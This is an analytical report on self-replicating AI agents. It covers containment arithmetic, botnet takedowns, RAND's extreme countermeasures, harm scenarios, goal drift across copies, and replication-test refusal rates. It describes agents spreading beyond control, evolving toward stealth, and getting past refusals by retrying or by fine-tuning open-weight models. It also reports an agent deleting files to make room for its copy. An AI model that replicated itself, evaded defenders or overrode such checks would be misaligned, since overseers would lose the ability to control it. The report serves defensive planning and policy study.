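Defenders can shrink a population of copies without finding them all at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the agent makes new ones. If the number of copies doubles every d days when nobody interferes, and defenders remove copies at a rate of m per day, then

growth rate = (ln 2 ÷ d) − m

If the doubling time is three days, ln 2 ÷ d is about 0.231. Defenders can hold the number of copies steady only if m is also 0.231, which means removing about 21 percent of them every day (1 − 2^(−1/3)). The percentage is slightly lower than the rate because the rate applies continuously to a number that removal keeps reducing.

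Starting with 1,000 copies, the number after 30 days would be:

| Share of copies removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 1,024,000 |
| 10% | About 43,000 |
| 20% | About 1,270 |
| 21% | About 870 |
| 30% | About 23 |

Three days is only an example, since nobody has measured the doubling time of a self-replicating agent on the real internet. Anthropic's researchers expect one on household devices to take days to double. If a worm doubled every day, defenders would have to remove half of its copies daily to stop it from spreading. The rented copy in the earlier example, which earned $5 an hour, needed 29 days to pay for a successor, so removing 2.4 percent of such copies a day would stop them from multiplying. An agent that has to earn the money for each new copy is therefore much easier to contain than one that spreads by breaking into computers, even if each copy is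 equally hard to find.

People have often cleaned hijacked machines far more slowly than this. If owners cleaned half the infected machines every year, they would remove only about 0.2 percent a day. The Conficker worm lasted for years partly because it was dormant, and people would probably respond much faster to an agent doing visible damage.

The formula also assumes that defenders can remove the same share of copies however many there are. But a team that cleans machines one by one has a daily limit. If it can clean 1,000 a day and the copies double every three days, it can keep up with only 4,000 to 5,000 copies. Beyond that, it falls further behind each day. Larger outbreaks require measures that remove many copies at once, such as an automatic update or a provider blocking every account that shows the same pattern.

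Delay is expensive for the same reason. At a three-day doubling time, defenders who start ten days late face ten times as many copies.

### Why a few survivors matter

Suppose defenders remove 99 percent of the copies in one day and then stop. If the remaining copies double every three days, they would return to their original number in about 20 days. Removing 99.9 percent would delay this by only another ten days. The Toronto worm came back this way from the one agent its researchers had missed.

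A small number of survivors may also die out by chance, especially if defenders keep looking for them. In a simple model where copying and removal happen at random, the chance that one survivor's line eventually dies out is the removal rate divided by the copying rate. If defenders kept removing 10 percent of copies a day (a rate of 0.105), this would be

0.105 ÷ 0.231 ≈ 46 percent

If ten copies survive, the chance that all ten lines die out is only 0.04 percent. Extinction would be much more likely with one survivor than with ten, although either result would look like a nearly complete shutdown.

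Copies that survive a purge may also be harder to remove than the ones defenders caught. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* compares an incomplete purge to an unfinished course of antibiotics, which kills the weaker bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. The commenter concludes that defenders shouldn't use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will eliminate all the agents it targets.

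A partial purge would make the remaining agents harder to catch only if the survivors have something they can pass on, such as a better way of choosing where to run. If they survived because nobody happened to check their machines, their copies will be no harder to catch. Even a partial purge would reduce the damage and give people time to patch. There is still good reason to prepare several measures and use them together, since an agent that loses its accounts one at a time can learn from each loss.

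### Why patching works differently

Cleaning a machine removes one copy, but another can infect it if the weakness is still there. Patching the weakness as well leaves one fewer machine for copies to infect. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between curing patients who can catch the disease again and making people immune.

Suppose that 10,000 machines share a weakness, and that each copy would make two more before someone removed it if none of its targets already had a copy. If owners only clean their machines, the number of copies levels off at about 5,000, because by then half of the attempts reach machines that already have a copy. It can stay there indefinitely, even if owners keep cleaning. If owners also patch each machine when they clean it, the agent runs out of targets and the outbreak ends, but only after about 8,000 machines have had a copy.

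Patching works better still before the agent arrives. To stop an outbreak from growing, owners must patch at least

1 − 1 ÷ R

of the vulnerable machines, where R is the agent's reproduction number when targets are plentiful. This is half of them if R is two, and 80 percent if R is five. Owners don't have to patch every machine, so defenders could stop a worm without ever locating all of its copies.

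A patch would make a machine harder for an AI agent to enter but not immune, since the agent could try another weakness on the same machine, perhaps a newly published one like those the Toronto worm exploited.

Patching doesn't stop a rogue agent from renting machines. If a cloud company closes the agent's account but lets it open another under a new name, the company has removed the copies running there but hasn't kept the agent from coming back. An identity check that the agent can't pass again would serve the same purpose as a patch.

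### What happened to the botnets

Past botnet takedowns give fairly good evidence that defenders can take control of a network, but much weaker evidence that they can remove every copy.

Copies of the Conficker worm generated a new list of web addresses every day and checked them for orders, so the operators could regain control by registering just one. Early versions generated 250 addresses a day, and companies worked together to register or block them in advance. A version released in March 2009 generated 50,000 a day, so the companies needed help from organisations that manage web addresses around the world. Together they mostly kept the operators from using the addresses, but copies of this version could also pass updates directly to one another, and the operators reached some machines that way. Blocking the orders did not remove the worm, which stayed installed on millions of computers.

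The Emotet malware spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold access to the computers it entered. It infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The operators ran it through several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over those servers and redirected the infected computers to police-controlled servers, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Police then used the botnet's update system to remove the malware from victims' computers.

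Emotet was back within ten months. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that its operators relied on another gang, TrickBot, to install the first new copies. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in 2020, after which Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims. By March 2022, Emotet was again a large botnet, though far smaller than before. Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals about the Resurgence* (2022) reports about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries.

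The police had removed most of the copies, but some of the people who could make more were still free. An AI agent with no operator wouldn't have a gang to rebuild it, but anyone with the same model and harness, including whoever first released it, could launch it again, so a complete shutdown might not last.

In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the operation disrupted the servers that controlled all four botnets. But taking over a command server doesn't repair the hijacked TV boxes, so other criminals could hijack them again.

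Emotet and Kimwolf both depended on central servers. An agent that carries its own model weights and makes its own decisions would have no such server, so police would have no central target to take down and no way to send an uninstaller to every copy at once. If the releaser had kept a command channel, though, police might be able to use it after an arrest.

A botnet can be hard to take down even if its copies need orders. Sality appeared in 2003 and lasted 23 years. In its later versions, infected machines passed orders to one another instead of relying on a central server. Cybersecurity Dive quotes Europol as saying that disrupting parts of such a network "does not necessarily bring down the wider network." Sality also spread by attaching itself to other programs, so it kept infecting new machines without any effort from its operator.

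The security company CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted the botnet on 31 August 2026. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that each infected machine kept a list of others it could contact and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. The machines accepted any computer that answered correctly, without checking who ran it. CrowdStrike's computers joined the network and replaced the real machines on the lists with themselves, which cut off more than 15,000 infected machines from the operator. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the botnet infected more than 11 million devices over its lifetime, though other reports describe these as internet addresses, which would make the number of devices lower.

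The operation shows that police can sometimes disrupt a network that has no central server. AI agents that share passwords and divide up targets, as the Toronto worm's copies did, also have to decide which messages to trust, so defenders might be able to join their conversations and mislead them. But a capable agent might notice the deception and change its methods, whereas Sality's weaknesses were permanent because its operator couldn't update the way its machines communicated.

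Sality also remains active on infected machines until their owners remove it. This is acceptable when most of the harm comes from an operator's orders, because those orders no longer arrive. Isolating the copies of an AI agent would achieve much less, because each could carry on with the instructions it already had.

Some criminals now build several command systems in case one fails. Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, had four, including one that stored server addresses in blockchain transactions, where nobody can delete them. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a coordinated operation against all four in May 2026. One operation may not be enough. Police struck StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Less than five months later, StealC was among the targets of another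 operation (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

### Extreme measures

If ordinary takedowns failed and the agent threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider measures that would also greatly harm people. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for RAND, an American research organisation. The study assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that poses an imminent threat to human well-being and the survival of the US government. It covers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

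A nuclear detonation in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one detonation would be strong over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the pulse might not destroy the machines running the copies. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse's strength tenfold, and the buildings that house large computing centres may offer considerable protection.

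The pulses could also cripple electricity grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate. The AI might recover better than people would. Vermeer thinks this option is extremely unlikely to be sensible, and that cutting power to particular data centres would usually be better if authorities know which ones to target.

**Shutting down the internet.** This would slow the agent's spread and make it harder for copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

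- Companies that run the internet's main networks could stop announcing the routes that traffic should follow. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies, most of which are probably based elsewhere.
- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system for looking up web addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an agent could still use the numerical addresses underneath.
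- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables that cross the oceans. There are more than 1,000 of these meeting points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest meeting points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

Shutting down the internet in any of these ways would severely damage hospitals, banks, power companies and anyone else who depends on it. It wouldn't remove the copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Text-only copies couldn't function without reaching their model, but a copy with its own weights could keep running and wait for the connection to return.

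**Sending AI after AI.** Defenders could release programs of their own. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", might spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Others, called "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue copies and delete them. Defenders would have one large advantage, since they could run their programs in whole data centres while the rogue AI had to take whatever hardware it could get.

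AI programs built to hunt down the copies would be hard to control. Restrictions that make a hunter safe might also make it too weak to win, and a hunter without them could become a second rogue AI. In 2003, somebody released a much simpler hunter called Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and downloaded Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks itself.

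Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably wouldn't be a reliable solution. AI tools seem somewhat more promising than the others but are still highly speculative. Vermeer recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and putting most of the effort into preventing one.

This bleak verdict applies to an AI far more dangerous than anything in the replication tests. By design, the study excludes local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres, which would be the most useful against a worm like those in Toronto or at Palisade. The difficulty of shutting down the whole internet is weak evidence that defenders would fail to contain a clumsy agent on a few thousand TV boxes.

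### Preparing a response

Governments already have much of what they would need for a coordinated takedown. The operation against the Sality malware involved the FBI, Europol, police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and private companies. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* presents it as an example of the US government's current cyber strategy, which calls for working with companies to disrupt criminal networks. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infections, is working with internet providers to notify the owners of infected machines. Shutting down a rogue agent would require many of the same organisations, plus model providers and companies that rent out GPUs.

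*Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that some of these companies plan now. Hosting companies could look for servers that call language models unusually often and check them for dangerous behaviour. Model providers could work out how to recognise and block requests from self-replicating agents. Payment companies could decide when to require stricter identity checks for accounts that seem to belong to agents. These measures target text-only agents and would do little against a weight-carrying agent on hijacked machines. The most useful preparation against that kind of agent is ordinary security work, such as patching and replacing default passwords.

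RAND has also studied how governments might respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers emergency planning in general. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Above all, they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could settle on an international response. The scenario was extreme, with AI controlling robots, drones and infrastructure such as water and power supplies, but governments would also need to know who or what was responsible in a smaller incident. A government that mistook one person's agent for a foreign state's weapon might retaliate against a country whose help it needed to shut down the copies.

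Some of this work has to happen before a release, because takedowns can take years to prepare. According to Kapko, Europol traces the work behind the Sality operation to 2017. An agent that doubled every three days would multiply a thousandfold in the first month.

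## How much harm could a loose agent do, and would its copies keep its goal?

A self-replicating agent built on 2026 models would probably do about as much damage as a bad computer virus, which can still cost billions of dollars. People who expect a catastrophe are mostly thinking of more capable agents, or of how an uncontrolled population of agents might evolve. The outcome also depends on whether later copies still pursue the goal the releaser gave the first one.

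### What replication adds to each kind of harm

Someone who could release an agent could instead keep it on their own computer and direct it. Replication adds to the danger only where a loose agent would do more harm than a controlled one, and that difference varies a lot between kinds of harm.

Some of the harm comes solely from the agent's replication. Owners lose the use of their machines and have to pay to clean them, as they did after the Morris worm. An AI agent might do more accidental damage than a worm because it improvises. In one of the Fudan experiments, an agent deleted existing files to make room for its copy.

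*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that a loose agent would fund itself through cryptocurrency scams, phishing and large volumes of spam. Criminals already do all of this, though agents could do it more cheaply and on a larger scale. A criminal could also start a hundred copies by hand and keep the profits, so self-replication adds little to the harm unless the police arrest the criminal.

A loose agent also leaves nobody to negotiate with. In 2021 a ransomware gang that had crippled Ireland's health service gave it the decryption tool for free, possibly because the attack had drawn too much attention. An agent that had lost contact with its releaser might never back down like that.

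**Sabotage.** Replication can greatly increase the number of victims. NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage by a US government estimate, and its makers couldn't have broken into all the companies it hit by hand. But they lost control of where it spread. Someone who wants to shut down one particular hospital or power company would do better to direct the agent, so replication mainly helps a releaser who doesn't care who gets hurt. Wiping a computer also destroys the copy of the agent running there.

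**Help towards mass-casualty attacks.** Replication probably adds least here. Suppose that an agent has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a workable plan each time it tries. If 10,000 copies each try once, independently of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

However, a person could get the same 63 percent by running one controlled agent 10,000 times, without breaking into computers and alerting someone. The copies also run the same model, so they have the same gaps in knowledge, and more copies won't help if the model can't do the task at all. Software also can't handle materials or work in a laboratory, so the copies would have to pay or persuade people to do it. Most of the danger comes from what the model knows and can do, whether or not it replicates.

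### Why some people expect a catastrophe

AISI calls uncontrollable replication by AI agents "a critical safety risk". The basic argument is that there could be many copies, with no way to recall them, and their abilities could improve. Someone who released an agent deliberately could also give it a destructive goal, as ChaosGPT's user tried to do in 2023.

The agent could become more capable without doing any AI research. A copy could download a better open-weight model whenever somebody published one, and a text-only copy could switch to a better hosted model. An agent too weak to do much harm when released could therefore become dangerous a year or two later, with its original instructions still in place. This seems the best reason to worry about a release that looks harmless at the time.

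Other versions of the argument rely on evolution. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems over people. Evolution has tended to produce creatures that protect themselves, gather resources and compete for dominance, and it could produce software that does the same.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, make a related argument in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in the open without anyone's control. They think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reaches human-level intelligence, since viruses and bacteria cause a great deal of harm with no intelligence at all.

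The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees about how close this danger is. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich compare today's AI development to the domestication of animals. Companies and customers decide which systems survive, and they usually want obedient ones, so even fierce competition needn't produce selfish AI. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

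This is a good answer to Hendrycks for ordinary commercial AI, but it offers little reassurance about a deliberate release. The releaser gives up control over reproduction on purpose, which creates the ecosystem scenario as soon as the copies begin to differ. Friederich and Boudry accept that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could gravely endanger society. They disagree with the biologists mostly about how likely AI is to get loose, which is no longer in doubt once someone has released it.

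Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that because some experts think society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They compare the situation to the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how a new animal virus could reach people, and stricter rules could have made that less likely.

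Müller and colleagues cite the Fudan and Palisade replication experiments as evidence that the threat is near. They say the experiments showed unauthorised copying and replication without explicit prompting, but in the main tests of both studies the researchers had told the agents to replicate. This weakens the experiments as evidence about agents acting on their own initiative, but not as evidence about a deliberate release.

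The precautionary argument is a good reason to take cheap measures early, but it is less useful for deciding on expensive ones because it doesn't include the probability of the worst outcome. The quoted version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, itself refers to "cost-effective measures".

### Why others expect a nuisance

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes text-only agents as unlikely to threaten human survival and compares them to computer viruses, which have caused large losses of money, time and trust without endangering civilisation. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science in May 2026 that self-replication was probably less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and other ordinary cybercrime. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out. He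 also thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate yet because it needs too much hardware.

That last point is central to the nuisance view. The models that can spread most easily are small, and defenders can use much better ones. A rogue population would also have far less computing power than the companies it had to keep up with. The 5,800 H100s in the earlier example amount to about 2 percent of a data centre with 300,000 similar chips. Taking many more chips would make the copies easier to find. Even if they kept improving, they might fall further behind the companies' models.

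Keeping itself running would also use up most of a copy's income. If a copy earns $5 an hour and costs $4 an hour to run, it has a fifth of its income left for everything else, including reproduction. A copy running on household devices would be short of computing power instead. On 15 TV boxes, it would have 34,000 tokens a day and would need many of them to replace boxes that people had unplugged.

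The defenders' advantage is unreliable for two reasons. A worm needs to beat only the security of the machine it is attacking, and even an excellent defensive model doesn't protect a clinic that hasn't installed it. NotPetya did its damage without AI, using a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Defenders also lose most of their advantage in models against a text-only agent, because it can use the best hosted models until their providers notice.

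The two views are compatible if they apply to different years. *Personality Self-Replicators* itself warns that the threat will grow as models improve, and that it may eventually merge with the threat from rogue models. The main disagreement is whether freely available models will become able to cause mass deaths before people have good defences against those attacks. If they do, the comparison with computer viruses will no longer be reassuring, although misuse of the same models by people who keep control of them would be just as worrying.

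### Would the copies keep the goal?

Ordinary file copying is exact. If an agent copies its weights, harness and instructions without changing them, the thousandth copy has the same written goal as the first. It may behave differently, since each copy works in different circumstances and interprets the instructions for itself, but errors don't build up from one generation to the next.

Errors can build up if copies edit the files they pass on. An agent might summarise its instructions to save space, or add a lesson that changes how its descendants interpret them. Suppose that each generation keeps the original goal with probability f. After g generations, the share of copies that still have it would be

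fᵍ

Growing from one copy to about 131,000 takes 17 doublings. If 98 percent of copies keep the goal at each doubling, about 71 percent of the final population would still have it. If only 90 percent do, the share falls to about 17 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for a released agent. The calculation also assumes that copies with the old and new goals spread equally well, which may be far from true.

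Agents may also change models, either to use a better one or because a provider has blocked them. *Persona self-replication experiment*, from April 2026, tested whether a persona could survive such a move. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to favour a mystical AI persona from Reddit. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the trained model then specified what a successor should preserve, and the two models produced 50 training conversations. The researchers used these to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o and, separately, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

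To test how well the persona had survived, researchers showed the original model pairs of answers to 50 questions and asked it which answers were its own. It chose correctly 29 times when the other answers came from the new GPT-4o and 26 times when they came from Llama, and neither result is clearly better than guessing. But all the models in these comparisons were given the persona's written description. When the new GPT-4o answered without it, the original model picked its own answer 49 times. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the description, which any copy can carry.

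This is mildly good news for a releaser who wants to preserve a goal across models, but the test has serious limits. It used 50 questions, so the original model's true accuracy against the new GPT-4o could be as high as about 70 percent. The researchers also rewrote the judging instructions after finding that the original model preferred exaggerated versions of itself. Finally, the test measured whether the successor sounded right, and an agent could easily keep its predecessor's way of talking while losing track of a plan that takes months.

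### Perfect copying and evolution

Evolution needs more than copying. The copies must differ, they must pass on their differences, and some differences must help them leave more descendants. Ordinary computer viruses copy themselves very well but don't seem to evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze use this example to question whether copying leads to evolution.

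Hintze (2026) tested this in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. An agent that copies its weights exactly can't evolve through them, because there is no variation for selection to act on. Hintze therefore built tiny models that reproduce less reliably. Each starts from a text, called its genome, that is also a program. Running the program trains a new model to repeat the text. The new model then writes out the text, any mistakes become mutations, and the cycle repeats.

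The first version had about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Each time, 14 or 15 were exact copies and the rest failed, because almost any change to the text broke the program. After Hintze added comments that the program ignored, a harmless mutation appeared in one comment, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

Selection could also make these models better at copying themselves. Hintze started a population of 100 with a model that produced exact copies only about 5.5 percent of the time. After 16 generations, the figure was 92 percent. In another population, Hintze chose parents only for how quickly they reproduced. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took over almost completely, but its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the whole population died out in the next generation.

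The next experiments are the most relevant to whether a goal would last. Hintze gave three lines of models extra content to carry and followed them for up to 300 steps:

- One carried a short story that had no effect on survival. It lost words, its meaning drifted, and it ended up 40 percent shorter.
- One carried 100 facts, which also had no effect on survival. By the end, 26 of the lines containing them had changed, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.
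- One carried instructions for playing a simple game, and Hintze selected for the score. It went from roughly chance to perfect play in 107 steps, while parts of its copying machinery that weren't under selection got worse.

A releaser's goal could be like the story. If pursuing the goal doesn't help the copies survive, nothing removes the copies that have garbled it. But Hintze's models had to write out the text from memory and made mistakes, whereas an agent can copy a file. Its goal would drift only if something changed the file, for example if the agent rewrote it.

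Hintze also tried letting models copy their weights with small random changes, but this mostly failed. Across 400 populations and four mutation rates, average scores on the game rose only from 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations broke the copying program faster than selection could remove them. In 12 populations, a mutation switched off the line of code that caused mutations, so those models copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. When Hintze tried to prevent this by stopping perfect copies from reproducing, all 80 of the new populations died out.

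The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to generate training text for a newly created model. After about two days on a powerful data-centre GPU, the new model could reproduce the genome almost exactly, but it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Hintze estimates that training 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one high-end gaming card.

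Hintze concludes that large, capable models are unlikely to evolve in these ways for now. Tiny ones could, and Hintze warns that somebody could evolve one to exploit a security weakness rather than play a game. A large model that copied its weights and then trained the copy on material it had inherited might avoid some of the problems, but Hintze didn't test this.

The experiments also didn't cover agents that pass on notes, which seem the most likely to evolve. Almost any change to Hintze's programs was fatal, but an agent can change its notes freely and still work, as *Personality Self-Replicators* points out. The changes needn't be random either, since an agent can write down what worked. An agent that carries its own weights could evolve this way too, even if the weights never changed. The underlying model would still limit the agent, because better notes can't supply every ability the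 model lacks.

### What kind of copy would selection favour?

If copies differ and pass on their differences, those that survive and reproduce best will become more common, whatever the releaser wanted. Sabotage costs money and attracts attention, so selection could favour copies that do less of it.

The earlier example of a copy that earns $5 an hour shows how strong this effect could be. If its descendants each spent their whole surplus of $1 an hour on reproduction, there would be about 4,100 of them after a year. Another line that earned the same but spent half its surplus on sabotage would have only 64 members. The saboteurs would make up about 1.5 percent of the total, even if nobody tried to stop them.

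bturtel, in *Darwin’s LLMs*, expects escaped AI systems to evolve towards stealth by using few resources and replicating slowly. That depends on how hard people are looking. Suppose a noisy line of copies doubles every three days when left alone, and a quiet line every ten. If nobody removes any copies, the noisy line wins easily. But if defenders remove 25 percent of the noisy copies a day and only 1 percent of the quiet ones, the noisy line shrinks while the quiet one doubles about every 12 days. Before long, most of the remaining copies would be quiet ones.

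Copies that avoid attention may still do harm. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* imagines a freelance programming agent that starts with $50 and teaches its copies what it has learned. One descendant discovers that it can take a client's deposit and disappear, and it makes dozens of copies before the freelance sites notice. The essay describes its scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, but the logic is sound, because selection for profit favours whatever makes money, and fraud and extortion can be very profitable.

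A copy could also behave quietly for a long time and then turn destructive. The CIH computer virus spread for months before it wiped data from infected machines on 26 April 1999. Selection doesn't remove a harmful instruction while it has no effect. An agent might eventually lose the instruction by rewriting its files, but exact copies would all keep it.

The biggest weakness in the argument from selection is that it describes what happens to a population over many generations. A mass-casualty attack would need to succeed only once. Suppose that a releaser starts 1,000 destructive copies, that defenders eliminate all of them after 30 days, and that each copy has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. The chance that at least one succeeds is

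1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3 percent

A 3 percent chance of catastrophe would be terrible, even if the agent died out. The one-in-a-million figure is only an assumption, and the true figure would be close to zero for a model without the necessary skills. But if a model had those skills, the releaser wouldn't need its copies to last, or to keep their goal for more than a few generations.

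## What stands between a person and a release?

No single measure would stop a determined person from releasing a self-replicating agent. Models often refuse to help, and computer-crime law already covers using an agent to break into other people's machines. But anyone can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, and investigators may never find the releaser. Most other measures, such as identity checks and safer household devices, make it harder for copies to spread after release.

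### Refusals

In the Palisade tests, some models often refused to break into a machine and install a copy there, while others rarely did.

| Model | Runs refused | Working copies, counting refusals as failures | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 (56%) | 12 of 82 (15%) | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 29 of 40 (73%) | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 (62%) | 9 of 124 (7%) | 19% |
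| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 (19%) | 16 of 59 (27%) | 33% |

These refusal rates can vary with the target, even for the same model. Air and colleagues found that the large Qwen model refused in none of its 114 runs against the second target but in 327 of 421 (78 percent) against the third. OpenAI's models refused more often with each release, from 6 percent for GPT-5 to 33 percent for GPT-5.1 and 56 percent for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's models showed no such trend, so better models don't necessarily refuse more.

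Refusals matter more over several hops because each copy gets the instruction again and can refuse it. If refusals count as failures, the large Qwen model's chance of three successes in a row falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 11,000.

But a releaser can simply ask again. If a model refuses 62 percent of the time, independently on each try, the chance that it agrees at least once in five tries is

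1 − 0.62⁵ ≈ 91 percent

Repeated requests to an API model are risky for the releaser because the provider can see them and close the account. Providers can also watch for dangerous behaviour that the model doesn't refuse, though this can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new internal monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost.

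No provider monitors someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. They can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing while keeping most of its other abilities. Other people may already have published a version that rarely refuses. Refusals might therefore stop someone acting on a whim, but would only briefly delay a person with some technical skill.

### Replication in the companies' safety rules

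Large AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. These frameworks could keep a model that can replicate itself away from the public, but the leading American companies have mostly stopped treating replication as a reason to hold back a model.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a warning line from Anthropic's testing, which was 50 percent success across five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts.

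Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks of about that length. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its own work on safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger so that some threshold would be in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication at the level it had first considered didn't require the stricter standard.

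A critical post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that the company had weakened the threshold without explaining why. Anthropic gave a reason in the policy's changelog, but little evidence for it. The decision looks more reasonable in hindsight, since models that can copy themselves have so far done little damage by doing so. Still, Anthropic made the decision before anyone had tested a whole chain of copies.

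The 2026 rewrite dropped replication from the thresholds, but the reasons given for the rewrite weren't specific to replication. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The July version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage important institutions from within, and for automated research. An agent that someone launches on a rented server doesn't fit any of these well.

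OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, let the company release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. One of the risk categories was model autonomy, which included replication. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split this category up. Self-improvement can still hold up a release, but OpenAI moved replication to a list of abilities for further research.

OpenAI's definition of replication covers a deliberate release, since it applies whether a model acts "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". OpenAI considered its understanding of the threat too immature to keep replication on its stricter list. To return to that list, replication would have to pose a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

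thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* responds that this was clearly untrue, because RepliBench had just shown models getting close to replication. Fortune (2025) reports that experts were split over the new framework as a whole and that some praised it for putting more emphasis on replication.

RepliBench is good evidence that researchers can measure replication, but it doesn't show that replication would cause severe harm. OpenAI's definition also makes such harm hard to show, because it excludes harm that depends on an ability OpenAI already tracks. An agent that spreads by hacking would be covered under cybersecurity, which still triggers safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger protections before release. This approach is sensible for hacking worms,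 but it could miss a text-only agent that rents its servers and pays for them with money from simple scams.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, partly brings replication back. One example in its top tier of loss-of-control risk is a model that can gain resources and expand while people are trying to stop it. OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory. According to Constantin, OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, which gave it a chance to reconsider replication.

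Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could gain resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Such a model is close to the rent-paying agent METR worried about. The February 2025 version dropped this threshold and added others for models that might deceive the people overseeing them.

**Chinese developers.** China's national guidance from September 2024 lists self-replication as one way AI might escape human control in the future. Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still treated it as one of five main risks in their February 2026 update. But the guidance isn't binding, and the laboratory's tests don't require companies such as Alibaba or Moonshot to withhold a model that does well on them.

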